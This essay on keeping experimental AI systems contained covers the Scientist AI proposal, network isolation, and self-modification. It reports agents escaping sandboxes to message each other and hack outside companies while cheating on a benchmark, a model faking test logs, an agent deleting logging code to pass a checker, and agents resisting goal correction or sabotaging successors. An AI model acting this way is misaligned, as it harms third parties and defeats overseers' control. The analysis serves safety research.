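*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the Scientist AI, the most developed current proposal for a system that only answers, as an alternative to general-purpose agents. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build it. He aims for a system that never acquires goals, unlike the kind of oracle Armstrong and O'Rourke feared, which has goals and is confined.

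The 2025 design has two components. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine gives probabilities for answers. In the Bayesian approach behind the design, the probability of an answer is an average over theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory).

Suppose a coding agent proposes to delete an old server, and the question is whether this will destroy customer records. One theory, that nobody uses the server, has a probability of 90% and implies a 1% chance of loss. Another, that a backup job still depends on it, has a probability of 10% and implies a 60% chance. The average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%. A system that relied on its best theory alone would report 1%. If the operator blocks anything above 5%, the two methods lead to opposite decisions. (These numbers are invented.)

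In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the components the Explainer and the Predictor. The Predictor can answer a question directly, or the Explainer can propose relevant statements, such as the steps of a proof sketch, and the Predictor then estimates the probability of each and averages over them. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue in *The Scientist AI* that only the component giving probabilities has to be strictly neutral, because a misleading or self-serving explanation does little harm if a neutral estimator then assesses it.

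#### Why neither component is meant to have goals

Ordinary language models learn to continue text written by people who had goals, including staying alive. LawZero's design changes the training data to avoid this. The sentence "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person wrote it at a certain place and time. The design keeps the plain factual form for data such as measurements, proofs, program outputs, and hypotheses whose truth is unknown. Whenever the data contain a claim, the Predictor must also estimate the probability that the claim is true. A thousand more flat-Earth posts would therefore teach it about the people who write them. Users ask questions in the factual form and, if the training works, get an estimate of the truth instead of an imitation of what somebody would say.

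The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset. Developers may never reward, rank or select a version of it because of what happened after people used its answers, a condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. Even choosing between two saved versions by their accuracy in real use would break this rule, because a version that influenced events to match its forecasts would look more accurate. Developers can add later events to the dataset as ordinary observations for a future training run. The Predictor keeps no state between queries.

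In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that earlier work on oracles had assumed they must learn by reinforcement, with rewards for good predictions. Such an oracle could benefit from lying now to obtain more computing power later, or from making the world easier to predict, for example by getting people killed. This criticism is fair for an oracle that aims for accuracy with no time limit, but less fair to Armstrong and O'Rourke, who limit the reward to one episode for much the same reason.

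Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the chance of this is at most C × R. They group all possible Predictors by training error, and R is the highest share of dangerous ones that random initialisation would produce in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, such as understating the risk of every step in a long plot.

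The argument depends mainly on C, because training routinely finds networks that are extremely rare among random ones, such as networks that can translate French. Bengio and colleagues would answer that training finds translators because translating well reduces the error, whereas nothing in their training signal favours a dangerous Predictor. That is plausible, but the theorem assumes a limit on C, and nobody has measured C or R for a real system. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a hidden optimiser in the network's weights could give coherent explanations while subtly biasing the answers that matter for safety, but they argue that doing so persistently would raise the training error.

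The guarantee is fairly narrow. It covers goals that arise inside the Predictor, but not misuse, honest mistakes, malicious inputs, interactions between several Predictors, or any agent that someone builds on top. Bengio and colleagues also list requirements for relabelling the data but don't give a finished algorithm.

#### A check on agents

Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a Scientist AI could help human scientists, assist research on safer superintelligence, and act as a guardrail for agents. When an agent proposes an action, the Predictor would estimate the probability of various harms, and ordinary code would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold set by people. The 2026 version applies the same check to the Predictor's own answers, comparing the probability of harm if it answers to the probability if it says nothing.

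In the interview, Bengio conceded that an agent trained separately, and against the guardrail, could learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly allows. He called the completely adversarial case hopeless. He proposed having the Predictor estimate its own uncertainty, so that the code can reject doubtful cases, and eventually training the agent and the guardrail together. The uncertainty estimate helps only if it stays accurate on inputs that mislead the Predictor. Joint training is more promising for an experimental system, because its developer controls both the agent and the guardrail.

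#### What LawZero has built and measured

LawZero's main product so far is the theory. Bengio described two planned experiments in the interview. One would train models of under about 10 billion weights from scratch with the new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would fine-tune larger existing models, which is cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. He also said that a little fine-tuning on anything lowers the benchmark scores of most open-weight models, probably because their developers had overfitted them to the benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell whether the new objective reduces capability.

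In published experiments, LawZero's researchers disturbed the internal activations of existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion weights while the models processed a chosen sentence. They either masked some activations or added random noise, then asked the models to identify the sentence. All the models could do so easily, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples in the prompt to tell masking from noise. Some developers use masking during training, so a model might take masking as a clue that it is in training and behave differently. This possibility is a reason to distrust a model's good behaviour in training, but the experiments did not test the Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

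### When answers become actions

When a model answers a question with a shell command, the answer becomes an action if a person runs it in a terminal. A scaffold can automate this step by prompting the model for a command, running it, adding the result to the next prompt and repeating. The same weights can therefore serve as an oracle in a text window and as an agent in a scaffold, so an answer-only boundary has to include rules about who or what may carry out the answers.

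Bengio accepts that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A program can list possible actions, query the predictor for the probability that each will achieve a goal, and choose the action with the highest. Suppose three plans have success probabilities of 60%, 80% and 90%, and harm probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5% and 20%. A program that selects only for success picks the third plan, while one that also limits the probability of harm to 1% picks the second. The predictor gives the same answers in both cases, so the safety of the combined system depends on the program that uses it.

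*Tools want to become agents* describes a subtler way for a planning system to become an agent. If people ask the system for the most effective plan that uses the resources they have, those resources include the system itself, which is clever and may be able to improve itself. The best plan may then be to run it as an agent. People can decline to do this, but only if they recognise that the plan includes it.

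*Oracle AI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, reports the objection that every oracle has a goal, because selecting a few correct beliefs from a vast number of wrong ones is itself an optimisation process. This is true in a sense, but what the process selects for matters a great deal. Choosing the belief that best fits a fixed dataset does not require changing anything outside the computer, whereas choosing answers by their later accuracy might.

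#### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even a forecast that nobody follows as advice can affect what it predicts. Suppose announcing that candidate A will win would persuade enough voters to make A win, and the same is true for B. Either forecast would be accurate, so an oracle scored only on accuracy could give either one, and its forecast would decide the election.

The counterfactual oracle avoids this by forecasting the election as if nobody read the forecast. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues similarly suggested making predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI does not exist or has no influence. In the later design, the Predictor instead estimates what would happen if the system published each possible answer. The scaffold then looks for an answer that would remain true after publication. If there are several, as in the election, it chooses among them by explicit rules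 that people can audit. If there are none, it can choose the answer that comes closest to remaining true.

This is an improvement because it moves the choice from a neural network to a written rule, but the rule would still determine who becomes president. Publishing nothing would be better, and the 2025 proposal includes a guardrail that withholds predictions likely to sway an election. The estimates may also be poor. Fornasiere and colleagues describe accurately evaluating such "what if the system said q" questions as an open problem.

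### Whether tools turn into agents

Gwern (2016) argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems limited to answering would lose out to systems that act. Part of the argument is economic. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each step, a 200-step task takes an extra 100 minutes. A company that drops the approvals will finish sooner and pay less.

Gwern argues that tools will be less intelligent than agents as well as less convenient. On this view, all problems are reinforcement-learning problems, in which a system improves by acting and learning from the results. An agent can decide which experiment to run, which data to collect and which calculation to spend more time on, while a tool is limited to what people give it.

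In the interview, Bengio replies by distinguishing between making the best prediction from the available data, which needs no agency, and choosing experiments to get better data. A good probabilistic predictor can estimate how informative an experiment would be, so a program could use it to choose experiments and apply the guardrail to each. The Predictor could also learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened next. Bengio also expects a capability advantage, because a model that learns causes should perform better when conditions change. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this, arguing that companies would already be investing in the approach if it made models more capable. Bengio answered that companies are focused on small improvements to their current methods, and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

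The reply works better against Gwern's claim about intelligence than against the one about economics. A program that chooses and runs experiments is an agent, regardless of how its predictor works. LawZero also no longer proposes building only a system that answers questions. Its announcement of the safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes agentic extensions as a current research direction, and Bengio explained to Wiblin that the world is demanding and building agents.

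Gwern's economic prediction has largely come true since 2016. Language models at first only produced text, but developers soon connected them to browsers, terminals and email. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, explains that agents make business sense and users want them. Agents also brought the problems that the designers of oracles had hoped to avoid. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, describes agents that had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified.

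The claim about intelligence is harder to judge. Today's agents gain a lot from reinforcement learning, but they build on models that first learned to predict an enormous body of text. Nobody has trained a Scientist AI at that scale for comparison. A guardrail works alongside agents, so it does not have to beat them in the market, but it must be good enough to evaluate what they propose. Bengio thinks a specialised guardrail could need less computing power than the agent it checks, but agreed that one of equal ability would roughly double the cost of computing.

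## Cutting experimental systems off from live networks

Whereas a guardrail judges each action an agent proposes, cutting the agent off from live networks lets it try many things without affecting anyone outside. This matters most in training, because a model learns to browse by clicking on links and to program by running code and seeing what breaks. Developers therefore have to let it act somewhere long before anyone trusts it to act on the world. They usually give it a practice environment with a browser, a terminal and some files, and strictly limit what it can contact from there.

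### Grades of network access

Network access comes in roughly five grades, and even the strictest leaves room for some harm.

| Access | What the system can do | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | Run code and use tools inside its sandbox | Damage to the developer's own computers; unauthorised messages to other agents on the same machines |
| Stored pages | Search and read copies that the developer saved earlier | The same, plus manipulation by hostile text in the saved pages |
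| Approved list | Contact a few named sites or services | Leaks to those services, attacks on them, and use of them as a way out |
| Reading the live web | Request any public page | Leaks through page addresses, overloaded sites, and changes that a request sets off |
| Writing to the live web | Post, upload, buy, log in and send messages | Almost anything a person could do online |

With stored pages, the model sends its search to an index on the developer's own computers and gets back a saved copy, so the site's owner never receives a request. Stored pages are also convenient for training, because every attempt at a question uses the same page and the correct answer stays correct. The developer can also leave out pages that give answers away. But the saved text may include a prompt injection, or a password that somebody published by accident. The password does no harm while the model can't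 contact the site that accepts it, so stored pages are much safer when the model has no live connection.

An approved list suits coding agents, which often need to download software packages. But if users can upload files to an approved site, the agent can publish there. And if an approved service has wider network access than the agent, a flaw in that service may give the agent the same access.

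A system that reads the live web also sends information out with every page request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* explains that a browser gives the website the full address it requested, and that websites commonly log those addresses. An attacker can try to trick a model into requesting an address that contains private information, such as a user's email address or the title of a document. If 100 characters of the address can each be any of 64 symbols, they can carry 100 × log₂ 64 = 600 bits, as much as 600 answers from a yes-or-no oracle.

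A request can also change the site that receives it. By convention, opening a page should not alter anything, but site owners can ignore it. A link that confirms a booking or cancels a subscription may take effect as soon as a program opens it. Large numbers of requests can strain a server too. If 5,000 copies of an agent each load 20 pages of a small museum's catalogue, the museum's server has to handle 100,000 extra requests.

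Once a system can write to the live web, network restrictions no longer prevent much, so the developer has to rely on the model's own tendencies and on narrower limits, such as withholding accounts and payment details or requiring a person's approval.

### The Hugging Face breach

In spring 2026, OpenAI was training several research models in environments where, in many cases, it had not enabled internet access or communication between agents. The agents were meant to be offline, but OpenAI let their sandboxes contact one service, which it hosted itself, so that models could install certain software packages. This service had limited internet access for downloading the packages.

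OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service to exchange messages, get online and break into other companies' systems. They sent the first message on May 12 and first gained unintended internet access on May 26. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the next stage did not know how significant it was. On July 4 the package service crashed under the agents' activity. Engineers had rebuilt it by July 8, and agents got back online the same day. They obtained Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and were running their own commands on the company's servers by July 11.

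OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, nearly eight weeks after the first unintended access. By then, agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A rule covering only internet access would not have prevented this. OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' role on July 21. Fortune (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services but does not name them.

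The agents were mostly trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face without raising their scores.

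This suggests that an agent is most likely to test a boundary when a task has no legitimate solution, because it runs out of permitted things to try. Newer models also give up less readily. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox, but that one long-running model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox.

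The test conditions also made an attempt more likely. After the breach, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the tendency can fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's ordinary scaffold and instructions. In the expected-loss formula used earlier, *p* was high and *q* was larger than the researchers knew. The hundredfold figure comes from a single test designed with hindsight, so it may not hold for other kinds of misbehaviour. Some agents recognised that the activity was unethical and refused to join in, but those that went ahead were enough to carry out the break-in.

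### New isolation rules in August

OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let work resume case by case. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes the rules that followed.

One rule requires stronger sandboxes for any workload that executes code written by a model. It also covers software that a model's output could compromise, such as a program that opens an agent's files to grade them. This risk is easy to overlook because the grading program may run outside the agent's sandbox and with more privileges.

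Under the network rule, a single compromise, whether of the workload or of a supporting service, must not by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. This addresses the July failure, in which a supporting service was the way out. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced programs' permanent privileges. The strictest requirements apply to all cybersecurity work and to Astra, a model then in development that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities.

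The benefit of a second barrier depends on how independent it is from the first. Suppose each barrier fails against 2% of attempts. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of attempts. If any attempt that gets past one barrier also gets past the other, the figure stays at 2%. The July agents chained several flaws together, and a model skilled enough to break one barrier is probably better than average at breaking the next, so the true rate is likely to fall between these figures.

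### Tests that were online by mistake

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The kind of boundary that OpenAI's models had to break through was missing in these tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models' instructions described the tests as simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

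Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The judgement seems fair, but the instructions must have made the behaviour worse. A model that might refuse to attack a real company has much less reason to refuse when its developer has told it that the company does not exist. Developers should therefore be especially sure of the network boundary before telling a model that it is in a simulation.

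A developer's isolation rules need to cover its contractors too. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story on US Rep. Lieu's website, describes a model under development at Meta that hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's access.

Around October 9, Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live web. The four misconfigured tests were never supposed to be online, so the rule's main advantage may be that it makes such mistakes easier to catch. When no evaluation may use the live web, engineers don't have to distinguish permitted traffic from forbidden traffic. They can block all web requests from the test machines at one point and treat any request that gets out as an alarm. This works only if every test machine is behind the block, including those that contractors run.

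### Training on a stored web

On September 20, when OpenAI's August rules already covered some of its work, one of the company's frontier models used a misconfiguration to access the web. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that OpenAI suspended its main training activities for almost two weeks. The August network rule concerned compromised components, but a configuration mistake is a different kind of failure because it can leave open a route that designers assume is closed.

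OpenAI announced a stricter rule on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Frontier models would now train without live internet access. They would instead use cached copies and simulated versions of the web, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models* (2026).

*OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gives the fullest account of the environment. OpenAI saves and indexes a large number of real web pages, and models practise searching and browsing on this collection. They can also run code and operate a computer. Models can use only the tools, files and services that their task authorises, and agents that are allowed to cooperate can share only specified resources. OpenAI now does all its reinforcement learning for frontier models this way.

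If a task is to find the cheapest train from Leeds to York on a given morning, the model searches the index, opens a saved timetable and gives an answer, which a grader can check because the timetable never changes. Buying the ticket is harder to practise because a saved page cannot process an order, but developers can build a working imitation of a ticket shop inside the sandbox. The model can then submit orders to a website, and if it buys forty tickets by mistake, no railway company receives the order. The idea is older than OpenAI's announcement. Huxiu compares the environment to WebArena, a research benchmark in which agents operate self-contained copies of sites such as a shop and a forum.

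#### The connections that remain

The training environment is not completely isolated. Huxiu lists connections for logs, performance metrics for the machines and the training run, and authentication, which checks the identity of a program or user. Kitson reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing processes need outside connections.

Some of these connections serve a safety purpose, because an agent could tamper with logs that never leave its own machine, and staff cannot stop a run they cannot observe. But each connection is also a possible route out, as the package service was in July. OpenAI instructed its strongest models to attack the new environment in tests that used hundreds of billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). In some of these tests, agents got out through a service that collects metrics. Other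 agents exchanged messages between machines that were supposed to be isolated from each other.

OpenAI says that it has fixed the flaws it found and that its monitoring now catches every attempt to get around the controls, though it accepts that stronger models may discover new weaknesses. An attacker in a test of a boundary should have every advantage, because the developer wants to find the weaknesses before an uninstructed model does. Huxiu reports that some commentators took this view, while others dismissed the results because the testers had given the agents all the tools they needed. The hints that testers gave in most of the messaging experiments save time, but they also mean that the results show which escapes are possible and give very little evidence of how often a model would attempt one unprompted.

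#### When the rule could change

OpenAI says it is training offline because alignment research, monitoring and internet security are not yet strong enough to allow live access. Kitson reports that the restriction will remain until OpenAI has developed stronger security measures. There is no obvious threshold for when any of these is good enough, so the decision depends largely on the company's judgement, and every month of delay hurts the company.

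Requiring written evidence would make that judgement easier to examine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A proposal to restore live access could reasonably require the same documentation. On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed sandboxing as the company's approach to containment during research.

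### What isolation costs

OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had required substantial engineering work and caused great cost and delay to frontier research. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The September pause added almost two more weeks. Isolation was not the only cause, since OpenAI was also expanding its monitoring and gathering more evidence about its models' behaviour. Some of the expense is also a one-off, because engineers can reuse the stored web for each new model, although they have to update it and test the barriers around it.

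Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted in October that a company should take on such burdens alone. In remarks to Fortune quoted by Ammon News, he said that keeping data centres separate from the internet would in effect require research teams to work inside them, "in Iowa or wherever else", and that it was unclear whether the safety benefit justified the overhead. His objection applies most strongly to complete physical separation. OpenAI chose a less burdensome approach, cutting off the models' tasks but keeping some of the connections that the infrastructure depends on. This approach was also less secure, as the escape through the metrics service showed.

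His point about acting alone is harder to answer, because a company that trains offline while its competitors do not will bear all of the disadvantage, while part of the benefit goes to outsiders whose websites its agents would otherwise have attacked. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access within about two weeks of each other, which reduces the disadvantage each faces relative to the other, but not relative to other developers.

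Offline training also resembles later use less closely than live training does. A saved page does not change while the model is reading it, and a simulated shop has only the faults its designers included. Real sites lock accounts after too many failed logins, go down without warning and contain messages from people who reply. A model trained without these conditions may be clumsier on the live web than one trained there, and developers will have to find out through offline tests or cautious use after training.

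The difference could affect safety as well as skill. If an unwanted purchase has no consequences in a simulation, training may reward a model for being careless with money unless the grader penalises it. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. Such a grader could mark down the forty train tickets even though the shop is imaginary. But it can only penalise mistakes its designers anticipated, whereas on the live web a stranger might complain about mistakes they missed.

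A model may also learn to recognise the stored web, for example because no page is newer than a certain date. Its good behaviour in training would then be weaker evidence of how it will behave after release. The Anthropic incidents are a warning about the opposite error, mistaking a real system for a practice one. A model that has only practised on imitations might make that error more easily, and after release most of the systems it can contact will be real.

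## Denying changes to itself

An agent's sandbox may contain its own instructions, the program that grades it and the software that monitors it. Blocking the agent's network access does not protect these components, and an agent that can edit them may be able to weaken every other limit on it. A ban on self-modification therefore has to specify which of these components it covers.

### What a system could change

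| Part | What a ban would forbid | Where the line blurs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retraining the model or editing its learned numbers | New examples in a prompt also change behaviour, though the weights stay the same |
| Scaffold | Editing the instructions, tools, memory rules or control code that later runs load | A saved note can work like a new instruction |
| Goal or grader | Changing the objective, the scoring program or the records it reads | Agents write tests to check their own work |
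| Safeguards | Weakening monitors, permission checks or the sandbox | Repairing a program may mean editing the monitoring code inside it |
| Successor | Choosing the data, training method or design of the next model | Fixing a bug in training code also helps to produce the next model |

Weights are the easiest of these to protect, because an agent can do its job without access to the files that hold them. Most self-modification today happens in the scaffold. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) explains that this appeals to developers because they avoid the cost of retraining, can work with models whose weights they do not have, and can read each change as text.

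Changes to an agent's scaffold are harder to define. For Wei and colleagues, learning a reusable procedure or changing the rules for memory can count as a change, but adding to a log or shortening a long conversation by fixed rules does not. A coding agent that saves the note "The full tests took nine minutes" has only recorded a fact. If it saves "Skip the slow tests" and later runs follow the note, it has changed how it works without editing any code. Wei and colleagues warn that temporary workarounds can become standing rules in this way, and that an attacker's planted instructions can carry over from one task to the next. A ban that covers only code would miss both problems.

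They set a stricter rule for the grader. An agent may revise its own internal critics and provisional checks, but not the final assessment, which includes the scoring, the verification of outcomes and the records that determine the result. The records matter as much as the scoring program because an agent that can edit a log of passed tests can change its result without changing the program that counts them.

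Safeguards often sit inside the scaffold. Wei and colleagues list sandboxes, permissions, approvals and logs among a scaffold's functions, so permission to "edit the scaffold", read literally, allows an agent to edit its own sandbox. A developer who grants this permission should list the files it covers.

A ban on designing a successor is the hardest to define. A strict version would stop a developer from using models for almost any AI research. A narrower version could leave the choice of data and objectives to people, or require a waiting period before developers use a new model for capabilities research.

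### Three ways to value a changed future

Whether an agent would change its own goal if it could depends on how it values the futures in which it has done so. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) compared three ways of valuing those futures. In their model, an agent takes an ordinary action at each step and chooses the utility function its next version will have. A utility function here gives each history of events a score between 0 and 1.

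Let uₜ be the agent's utility function at step t and hₜ the history up to and including that step. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. The three valuations are:

- Hedonistic: E_same[uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + …]
- Ignorant: E_same[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + …]
- Realistic: E_actual[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + …]

E_same is the average over what would happen if the agent kept choosing actions as it does now. E_actual is the average when each changed version chooses its own actions. The hedonistic agent scores the future with the utility functions it will have then, while the other two use the one they have now. Only the realistic agent takes into account that a changed version of itself would act differently.

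Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent has three games left, scores 1 for each win and does not discount later wins. It wins 60% of games when it plays to win and 10% when its utility no longer depends on winning. It can send the command during the first game and still play that game to win.

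| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1.8 | 3.0 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 1.8 | 1.8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 1.8 | 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 | Declines |

The hedonistic agent gets full marks whatever happens on the board. Everitt and colleagues note that, in the worst case, it would afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy those marks and could be hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no reason to send or avoid sending the command, so it might send it by accident.

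"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (Everitt et al., 2016) proves that if an agent starts out optimal by the realistic valuation, every version it turns itself into will also act optimally by the original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its own code. Its designers do not need to penalise self-modification, which would be hard to do without also penalising useful changes.

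The proof makes demanding assumptions. The agent must know how each change would affect its later behaviour, and it must choose perfectly from the start. Its beliefs about the world and its utility functions must not depend on which changes it has made. The result also covers only changes to the agent itself, so a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

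The realistic agent protects its original goal even if the designers got that goal wrong, so it will resist their attempts to correct it. This is a further drawback for an experimental system, whose developers expect to make many such corrections. If the designers meant the goal to improve as the agent learned more, the agent also has a reason to stop learning.

Everitt and colleagues doubt that anyone could keep a highly intelligent agent from finding ways to modify itself, so they prefer agents that do not want to, much as the non-adversarial principle recommends. That is a sensible long-term aim, but today's language models have no explicit utility function to inspect. Developers can therefore check who has permission to edit the goal and the grader, but not which of the three valuations a model comes closest to.

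### Whether a capable system would seek improvement

The classical claim, based on the instrumental convergence thesis, is that a capable system will try to improve itself. Each improved version could then improve itself further, until people could no longer control the result. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts the premises of this argument but disputes the conclusion. If people have reason to fear a more capable AI whose goals may differ from theirs, then so does an AI that is considering whether to build one. (He adds that talk of an AI's fears and reasons can be metaphorical without weakening the argument.)

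He tests several ways out for a paperclip-making system, AI1, that could create a better one, AI2:

- AI1 could give AI2 a copy of its own objective. But if the objective credits each system only for the paperclips it makes itself, AI1 has created a stronger competitor.
- Both could share a single objective. But training can instil a goal that merely went along with reward. AI1 may have come to value bending metal, and AI2 may come to value casting it.
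- AI1 could make exact copies of itself. But if its goal is to maximise the metal that AI1 bends, each copy will pursue its own version of that goal and compete for metal.
- AI1 could run on faster hardware. Salib considers this less risky for AI1, but it might require building a chip factory, which people would have a good chance of noticing.

Something like the second problem has happened in a real experiment. Researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in an environment that always had more chests than keys, and rewarded it only for opening chests. When they put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

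Salib then asks in what order a system would acquire three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. He thinks the order given here is by far the most likely of the six possible, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will plateau around human-level ability, at least if the AIs can decide the matter. If alignment turned out to be easy, people would probably solve it soon too.

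Salib's AI and the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues both judge a successor by their own present goals. The realistic agent will accept a beneficial change because it can foresee the result, but Salib's AI holds back because it cannot. The dispute therefore depends largely on how well a system can predict its successor's goals.

Salib's argument that an AI system has reason to fear modifying itself is strongest for retraining, which can alter a model's goals in ways that nobody knows how to read from the weights. An agent that adds a better search tool to its scaffold has much less to fear, because the weights stay the same and the change is a few lines of readable code. The argument therefore gives developers the least reassurance about the easiest kind of self-modification.

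Salib's argument also covers only systems that act on goals of their own. He says it does not apply to narrow tools that people use to improve AI, which he calls a serious danger, or to people who advance capabilities themselves. A system with good reason to avoid a successor may also have reason to stop people from building one. Salib suggests that such systems might corrupt researchers' data or add bugs to their code. He says this might save humanity from superintelligence, but it would also sabotage a developer who needs to retrain a flawed model.

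### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In practice, agents already edit their scaffolds because people ask them to. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, considered such proofs impossible in practice and replaced them with tests. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, at first just one, and repeats a loop:

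1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The program tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

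The underlying language model never changed. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves finer editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick the best. In a comparison run, the original agent wrote all the changes, and progress soon tapered off.

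The best scaffold also worked with other models. It raised the SWE-bench score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, from 19.0% to 59.5%. A ban that covered only the weights would have allowed all of these gains, so a developer who wants to limit a system's capabilities has to control the scaffold too.

Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with strict time limits and limited network access. The agents could modify only their own Python code, and the archive recorded every change. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the research, says in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that people supervised the work. But according to Zhang and colleagues' paper, the program evaluated each change without human intervention, so supervision must have meant monitoring the runs and reviewing changes, not approving each one.

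The agents also had no access to the program that managed the archive and chose the parents. Zhang and colleagues give their limited computing budget, not safety, as the reason for keeping that program fixed, and they propose letting agents edit it in future. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents go further by making the modification procedure itself editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another less restricted system, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

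#### How an agent passed the check without fixing the problem

The underlying model sometimes wrote as if it had used tools when it had not. Sakana AI reports that in one case the model wrote a log of passing tests that it had never run. It later treated the log as evidence that its code worked.

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate 150-round test to see if the system could stop the model from imitating tool calls instead of making them. The agents' code added special markers to the record whenever the model really used a tool. A checker then looked for those markers in the model's ordinary text, where they would indicate an imitated call. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with a partial but genuine solution. Another scored a perfect 2 by removing the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them, which left the problem in place but kept the checker from detecting it.

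The team had hidden the checker's code from the agents, and found that gaming was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding it did not prevent gaming in this case because the check relied on markers produced by code that the agents could edit, and only an instruction protected that code. A design boundary would have put the logging, as well as the checker, outside the agents' reach. The archive contained the exact change, which made it easy to find out what had happened.

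### The Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a more recent system, a research agent with this separation built in from the start. One person ran it on fourteen problems in October 2026, and the models cost roughly $180. Four of its results in quantum information improved on the best published ones.

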